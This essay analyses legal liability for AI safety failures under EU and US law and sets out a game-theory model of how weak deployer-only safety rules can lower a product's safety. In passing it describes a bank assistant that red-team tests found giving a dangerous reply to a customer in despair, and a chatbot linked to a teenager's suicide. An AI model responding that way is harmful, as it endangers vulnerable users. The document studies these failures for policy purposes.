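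The Act's bans apply to every system, and one of them forbids AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The Commission says companies may need to build safeguards into an AI agent's design to comply. The ban could apply to a lender whose assistant pressed desperate customers into harmful loans. The ban fits the bank's case poorly, because the assistant overlooked the customer's despair and did not try to change her behavior.

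High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin also get a grace period. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified the scope of this grace period. In general, the Act covers such systems only after they are significantly modified. A bank therefore has a reason to launch a scoring system before December 2027 and then avoid large redesigns, including some that would make it safer.

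### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. EU countries must turn it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products placed on the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

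Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or over the internet. DataGuidance's *EU* cites a recital, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, that treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, so a bank gains no protection from having skipped its safety tests.

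The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. Of the three failures the bank's red team found, only the reply to the customer in distress could easily lead to a claim. An unwanted payment pause may cost a customer money, but she would have to recover it under other laws.

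Manufacturers of defective products and of defective components are both liable, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A component can be intangible, so a language model inside a chat assistant would probably qualify. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* says that liability moves to anyone who substantially alters a product outside the manufacturer's control and markets it again, unless the damage comes from a part that the alteration did not affect. A developer could use this rule against a customer whose fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. The customer would answer that the model gave the same dangerous reply before the change.

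The directive increases companies' potential liability for leaving software flaws in place, though it doesn't order them to make repairs. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the product is unsafe because it lacks an update that was within the manufacturer's control. That exception would be a bigger problem for Anthropic, which could change Fable 5's safeguards for every customer at once, than for Meta, which cannot update a bank's copy of Llama.

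The directive also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A court would have to decide whether this exclusion protects a company like Meta, which gives a model away but profits from related business.

### The bank's reply in court

Suppose the bank launches its assistant in 2027 and a customer takes her own life after receiving the reply. Her family sues the bank and the model developer.

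The companies could argue that the family is complaining about information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In a 2021 case against the Austrian publisher Krone, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The bank could compare its assistant's reply to that column.

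The family would answer that a newspaper only prints an author's advice, whereas the assistant produced the reply itself and failed to react to what the customer had written. This is the stronger argument, because safe behaviour in a conversation is part of how the software works. But the Krone case concerned the old law and a printed newspaper, so neither side can be sure how a court would apply it to a chatbot.

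Next, the family must show that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court would consider how the bank presented the assistant, what it could do, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. People could expect more safety from an assistant advertised as a helper for every worry than from one presented as able only to explain mortgage terms. The court can also consider safety requirements in other laws. A breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules could help a family in another case, but those rules begin almost a year after the directive applies and will not cover this assistant.

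The red team's experiment would help divide the blame. The model alone gave the dangerous reply in 9 of 50 runs, which suggests that the component was defective before the bank added anything. The developer would reply that the full product failed in 14 runs. The developer escapes liability if it can show that the defect came from the bank's design or instructions, but that is hard when the model also fails alone. Courts can order companies to disclose such evidence, and may presume a defect if a company refuses.

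The family may find it hardest to show that the reply contributed to the death, since the customer was in despair before she opened the chat. A judge may presume the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that the link is likely. This helps more with questions about how the model works than with questions about a person's state of mind.

### Joint liability and indemnity clauses

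If both companies are liable, they are *jointly and severally* liable, which means the family can claim the whole sum from either. The company that pays can then ask the other for its share. In this example, the damages are €400,000, and the national court attributes 60% to the bank and 40% to the developer.

| Situation | Family receives | Bank bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract doesn't change the shares | €400,000 | €240,000 | €160,000 |
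| The bank has agreed to cover the developer's losses | €400,000 | €400,000 | €0 |
| The bank is insolvent and pays nothing | €400,000 | €0 | €400,000 |

The Llama licence contains an *indemnity*, a promise to cover Meta's losses. Such a clause cannot reduce what the family receives, because the directive forbids companies from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. To the extent that national law enforces it, the clause can still determine which company bears the cost, and so which company saves money by preventing the next case.

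The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek reimbursement from a very small or small company that supplied a software component. This protects a start-up that sells a filter to a bank, but would not apply to the large model developers.

Indemnities in the customer's favour usually don't cover safety failures. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over a model's output. That would help the bank if the assistant copied a newspaper article, but not if the assistant's advice contributed to a death. A bank that wants protection against claims over a death has to negotiate for it.

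### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so the division of duties varies between states. Colorado's 2024 AI law, in its original form, concerned discrimination in important decisions such as lending and hiring. It would have required deployers to assess their systems and manage the risks, and developers to give deployers documentation. Developers would also have had to warn the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days of discovering, or receiving a credible report from a deployer, that a system had probably caused discrimination. The EU's Code of Practice has no such duty to warn other customers, although Colorado's would not have covered the reply about life insurance. Colorado's legislature postponed the law in 2025, before any of these duties took effect.

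California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires the company that offers the chatbot to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. A separate developer of the model does not have this duty. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it would probably not apply to the bank either.

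American courts have also considered whether a company that supplies part of a product can be liable. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son took his own life in 2024. Under American product law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. The mother argued that Google had done the latter by helping to integrate its technology into the app. Google replied that it had not designed or run Character.AI.

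In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the claim against Google to proceed. She ruled only that the mother's allegations, if true, would be enough to support the claim, and did not decide whether Google had contributed to a defect. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so it never decided how much help with integration makes a supplier liable. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of customers through automatic sign-up has a better defence than Google had, because it takes no part in designing their products.

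## A formal model of rules that bind only the deployer

California's law on companion chatbots binds the company that offers the chatbot, but not a separate developer of its model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) argue in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a rule that binds only deployers can leave a product less safe than no rule would, because the developer may do less about safety once the law requires the deployer to do more.

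The paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. It uses a game-theory model in which each company chooses whatever earns it the most, knowing how the other will respond.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version has one developer, one deployer and one quality, safety.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Safety of the model when the developer hands it over |
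| β₁ | Safety of the finished product |
| r | Revenue that each unit of safety brings in |
| δ | The developer's share of the revenue, between 0 and 1; the deployer gets 1 − δ |
| c₀, c₁ | How expensive safety work is for the developer and the deployer |
| θ_G, θ_D | The lowest safety the law allows for the model and for the finished product |

The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces the two floors, θ_G and θ_D. A floor of zero means no rule.
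2. The developer raises safety from zero to β₀.
3. The deployer raises it from β₀ to β₁, or leaves it where it is.
4. The companies share the revenue.

Each company's profit is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own work:

Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Deployer's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Cost rises with the square of safety work, so each improvement costs more than the last, and doubling the work quadruples the cost. Either company can refuse to take part, in which case there is no product and both earn nothing.

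### A floor that lowers safety

Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the companies share the revenue equally. The safety scale is arbitrary, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the product passes half its tests.

Without a rule, each company does safety work until the cost of a little more equals its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 on safety and makes a profit of 0.1875.

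Now the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the finished product, slightly below what the companies achieved by themselves. The deployer must reach 0.49 whatever model it receives, so the developer can invest nothing. This saves the developer 0.0625, while safety falls by only 0.01 and its revenue by 0.005. The deployer then makes the entire safety investment, at a cost of 0.2401, and stays in business because it still makes a profit of 0.0049.

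The table compares this result with the results under other rules. Its figures come from putting these values into the paper's formulas with the revenue split held fixed, whereas in the paper's proof the companies bargain over the split.

| Rule | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.38 on the deployer | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
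| Floor of 0.49 on the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 1 on the deployer | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the deployer | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule backfires only if the floor is between 0.375 and 0.50. Within that range, a floor of 0.49 barely reduces safety, but a floor of 0.38 reduces it by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer keeps investing 0.25 because cutting its investment would lose it more revenue than it saved. Above 0.50, the rule requires a safer product than the companies would have made without it.

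That range helps explain the paper's title. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer defines a "weak" rule as a floor at or below the safety level the companies would have reached without regulation. A strong rule that binds only deployers can raise safety a great deal, as the floor of 1 does, although in this example the developer takes all the profit.

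A regulator could easily set a safety floor below what companies already provide without realizing it. It can't observe how safe products would be without its rule, and it may apply one floor to very different industries, so a floor that is strict for toymakers could be weak for banks.

### Why a promise is not enough

Both companies prefer the last row of the table to the first, and so would their customers. The companies do not reach it on their own because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue that work brings in.

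Suppose they promise each other to do more. The developer will invest 0.5 and the deployer will raise the product's safety to 1, which would earn each of them 0.25. If the developer keeps its promise, its money is already spent when the deployer's turn comes, and the deployer can earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. Final safety is then 0.75, and the developer earns 0.125, less than if it had never made the promise. A developer that foresees this invests 0.25 from the start.

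This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party gains by doing less, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The two floors solve it by preventing either company from doing less. Laufer and colleagues call this kind of regulation a commitment device and point out that both companies would pay to have it. In the example, each would pay up to 0.0625, the difference between 0.25 and 0.1875.

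A contract could do the same if it specified how much safety work each company must do and a court could check that work. In a June 2025 revision of their paper, Laufer and colleagues note that their floors can be read as such a contract, one that does more than divide revenue. A large bank might negotiate one, but the charity couldn't get any of its terms changed. The companies would also have to agree on a measure of safety first, which is difficult for failures such as the reply about life insurance.

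The paper also suggests that the gains from commitment may help explain why AI companies ask for regulation. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) offers a less flattering explanation, quoting Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission that a large company has the resources to follow more rules while a small one may struggle. The game gives another reason for suspicion. The developer earns 0.25 when the rules bind both companies but 0.41 when a strong rule binds only the deployer, so a developer that cared only about profit would lobby for strict duties on its customers.

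### What the theorems claim

The example uses convenient numbers, but Laufer and colleagues prove two general results for the safety-only game with squared costs. The first is that some weak floor on the deployer will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The proof follows the reasoning in the example. If the floor is only slightly below the unregulated level, the developer loses very little revenue by cutting back but saves a lot of work.

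The range of floors that backfire depends on how the revenue is split. If the developer received only a fifth of it, the developer would lose less by leaving safety to the deployer, but it would also save itself less work. In the example, the rule would then backfire only for floors between 0.45 and 0.50.

The second result is that some pair of floors makes the product safer and both companies richer. The regulator can set the developer's floor slightly above what the developer would have invested anyway, and raise the floor for the finished product by twice that margin. For example, with floors of 0.35 and 0.70, each company earns 0.2275 instead of 0.1875.

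Bargaining over the revenue does not prevent backfiring. In the paper's proof, the companies learn of the 0.49 floor and then choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. The developer takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as before, while the deployer makes no profit. If they instead choose the split that maximizes the lower of their two profits, the developer takes about a quarter of the revenue and invests nothing. Safety falls to 0.49 under both splits, although the developer stops investing only under the second.

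Both versions of the paper also analyse a game in which customers pay for performance as well as safety. The revised version proves that, when costs are quadratic, backfiring occurs in every such game where both companies would invest in both qualities without rules. This includes games where work on one quality makes the other cheaper or somewhat more expensive to improve. A rule cannot reduce the companies' investment in safety if they would invest nothing in it without the rule.

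The mutual benefit result holds under narrower conditions. When safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, the market may already reward enough work on both, and these floors may not increase profits.

Adding performance also makes the example less extreme. If customers value performance as much as safety and both cost the same to improve, the deployer under the 0.49 floor earns 0.1924 instead of almost nothing. Without the rule it would earn 0.375, so it still loses about half its profit.

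### One number for two kinds of work

In the game, a unit of safety from the deployer is a perfect substitute for one from the developer, but in practice the two companies do different work. Laufer gives the example, in Fast Company Middle East, of software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer decides how to train and test the general model, while the medical software company decides how to validate it in clinics and when a person should review a summary. He adds that the software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the model.

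This difference can limit how far the developer cuts its safety investment. Suppose safety work costs the deployer four times as much as it costs the developer, perhaps because the deployer has to build filters around a flaw that the developer could remove by training. Without a rule, final safety is about 0.31. With a floor of 0.30 on the deployer, the developer cuts its investment from 0.25 to about 0.11. It can't cut further, because the deployer would then lose money and abandon the product.

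But the difference between the two companies' safety work can also hide the damage. A bank might meet a legal minimum for safety by improving its fraud filters while the developer does less work on how the model responds to despair. A regulator that adds the two kinds of work together would see an unchanged score, even though the customer in the bank's test is worse off.

The game also assumes that a deployer can only add safety. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning for performance can reduce safety, and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals. A safety floor on the finished product would give the deployer a reason to test for this loss, a benefit that the game leaves out.

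### Whether customers pay for safety

Even without a rule, both companies invest in safety because safer products bring in more revenue. Car makers once doubted this. Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) describes how Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage from its safety campaign. Three years later, Volvo shared its three-point belt with the rest of the industry, a decision Arbel considers sound. Car buyers could at least see a seat belt, but a bank's customers can't see whether its assistant has a filter for signs of despair.

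Backfiring is a smaller problem when customers pay little for safety. If each unit of safety brings in a tenth as much revenue as in the first example, final safety without a rule is only 0.05. A floor on the deployer then backfires only if it is set between 0.0375 and 0.05, and a floor of 0.1 would double safety. The case against weak rules on deployers is therefore strongest in markets where customers already pay well for safety, where regulation is also least urgent.

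Many developers charge by the amount of text a model processes instead of taking a fixed share of what the deployer earns. A developer paid this way benefits from a safer product only if people use it more. It may invest little in safety even without a rule, so it would have little investment to cut if a rule bound the deployer.

### Knowledge and enforcement

The game may understate the danger of a rule that binds only the deployer, because it assumes the deployer sees exactly how safe the model is and adds whatever is missing. The charity's engineer cannot do this, because most developers publish too little about their safety tests. If a deployer under the 0.49 floor believes the developer has invested 0.25 when it has invested nothing, the deployer adds 0.25, its most profitable amount, and thinks the product has reached 0.50. Final safety is only 0.25, half of what it was without the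 rule.

The developer also has to know which rules its customers face and what they can afford before it can tell how far it can cut back. OpenAI did not know that some of its customers were making toys. A developer in that position cannot calculate its best response to each deployer, although it could still decide that safety in toys is the toymaker's job.

Another strong assumption is that enforcement is perfect, so nobody in the game breaks the rules. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that most work on governing AI focuses on the content of rules and focuses too little on the institutions needed to create and apply them. One of her examples is a register of the most advanced models. To enforce a floor on deployers, a regulator would need to know who they are and reliably measure how safe their products are.

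The developer still has an incentive to cut back when enforcement is poor. If the developer in the first example thinks there is an even chance that the deployer will ignore the 0.49 floor, its best choice is to invest 0.125. Safety is then 0.49 if the deployer obeys and 0.375 if it doesn't, or about 0.43 on average. This average is lower than safety under perfect enforcement because the developer relies partly on a duty that the deployer may not carry out.

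### Competition and products of one's own

The proofs cover one developer and one deployer. The paper also gives an example with three deployers, in healthcare, law and finance, where the same floor reduces safety in all three. Laufer and colleagues leave competition for later research, though it could change the result considerably.

A deployer in the game accepts any profit above zero because it cannot switch to another developer. Suppose the bank could earn 0.1 by using another developer's model. Under the 0.49 floor, its current developer would have to invest about 0.11 to keep it as a customer. If the alternative were worth 0.1875, the bank's profit before the rule, the developer would do best to keep investing 0.25, and the rule would not backfire. But other developers have the same incentive to invest less, so the bank is protected only if they compete for its business on safety.

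Many developers also run their own products. OpenAI uses its models in ChatGPT, so it has a reason to train them to respond well to despair whatever the law requires of a bank. Suppose the developer's own chatbot brings in an extra 0.5 for each unit of safety in the model. Without a rule, the developer invests 0.5 and the bank's product reaches a safety level of 0.75. If a rule requires the bank's product to reach at least 0.74, the developer cuts its investment to 0.25, the level its own chatbot justifies. It would have less reason to keep up safety work that only other companies' products need, such as making a toy safe for a four-year-old.

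The game also lasts only one round, so it leaves out longer-term effects. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* considers two of them. A weak law may make stronger ones politically acceptable, or it may let legislators say they have already dealt with the problem. The essay finds the evidence unclear. A developer that expects to face its own floor in a few years would have a reason to keep its safety staff.

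### Use-case rules and the missing evidence

The paper seems to contradict the recommendation in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) that regulation target the uses and impact of AI. The two are compatible if a law defines the risk by the use but gives duties to both companies. For example, a rule for medical software could require the software company to test its product in clinics and the developer to test the model on medical conversations. The paper's warning applies when lawmakers target a use and assume that only the company closest to the user should have duties.

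The proofs do not use data on how real developers behave. Laufer and colleagues used a game because they considered it too difficult to test each kind of regulation in practice, and Laufer says the game does not measure the effect of any existing law. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* gives outside safety audits as an example of what a developer might cut, which makes the prediction easier to check but does not confirm it.

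OpenAI holds its customers solely responsible for what their products generate, and Meta's licence leaves deployers to judge whether a use is appropriate. These terms look similar to the free-riding in the game, but both companies wrote them for their own commercial and legal reasons, and the terms don't show that either company did less safety work because a law bound its customers. To show that, a researcher would need evidence that a developer reduced its work after such a law appeared and would not have done so otherwise.

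California's law took effect in January 2026. A researcher could give the same conversations about suicide to models released before and after that date, and compare the results with those for risks the law does not cover. Even a clear decline would be hard to interpret, because developers change many things between versions and sell the same models far beyond California. Records of developers' spending on each kind of safety work would be better evidence, but developers rarely publish them.
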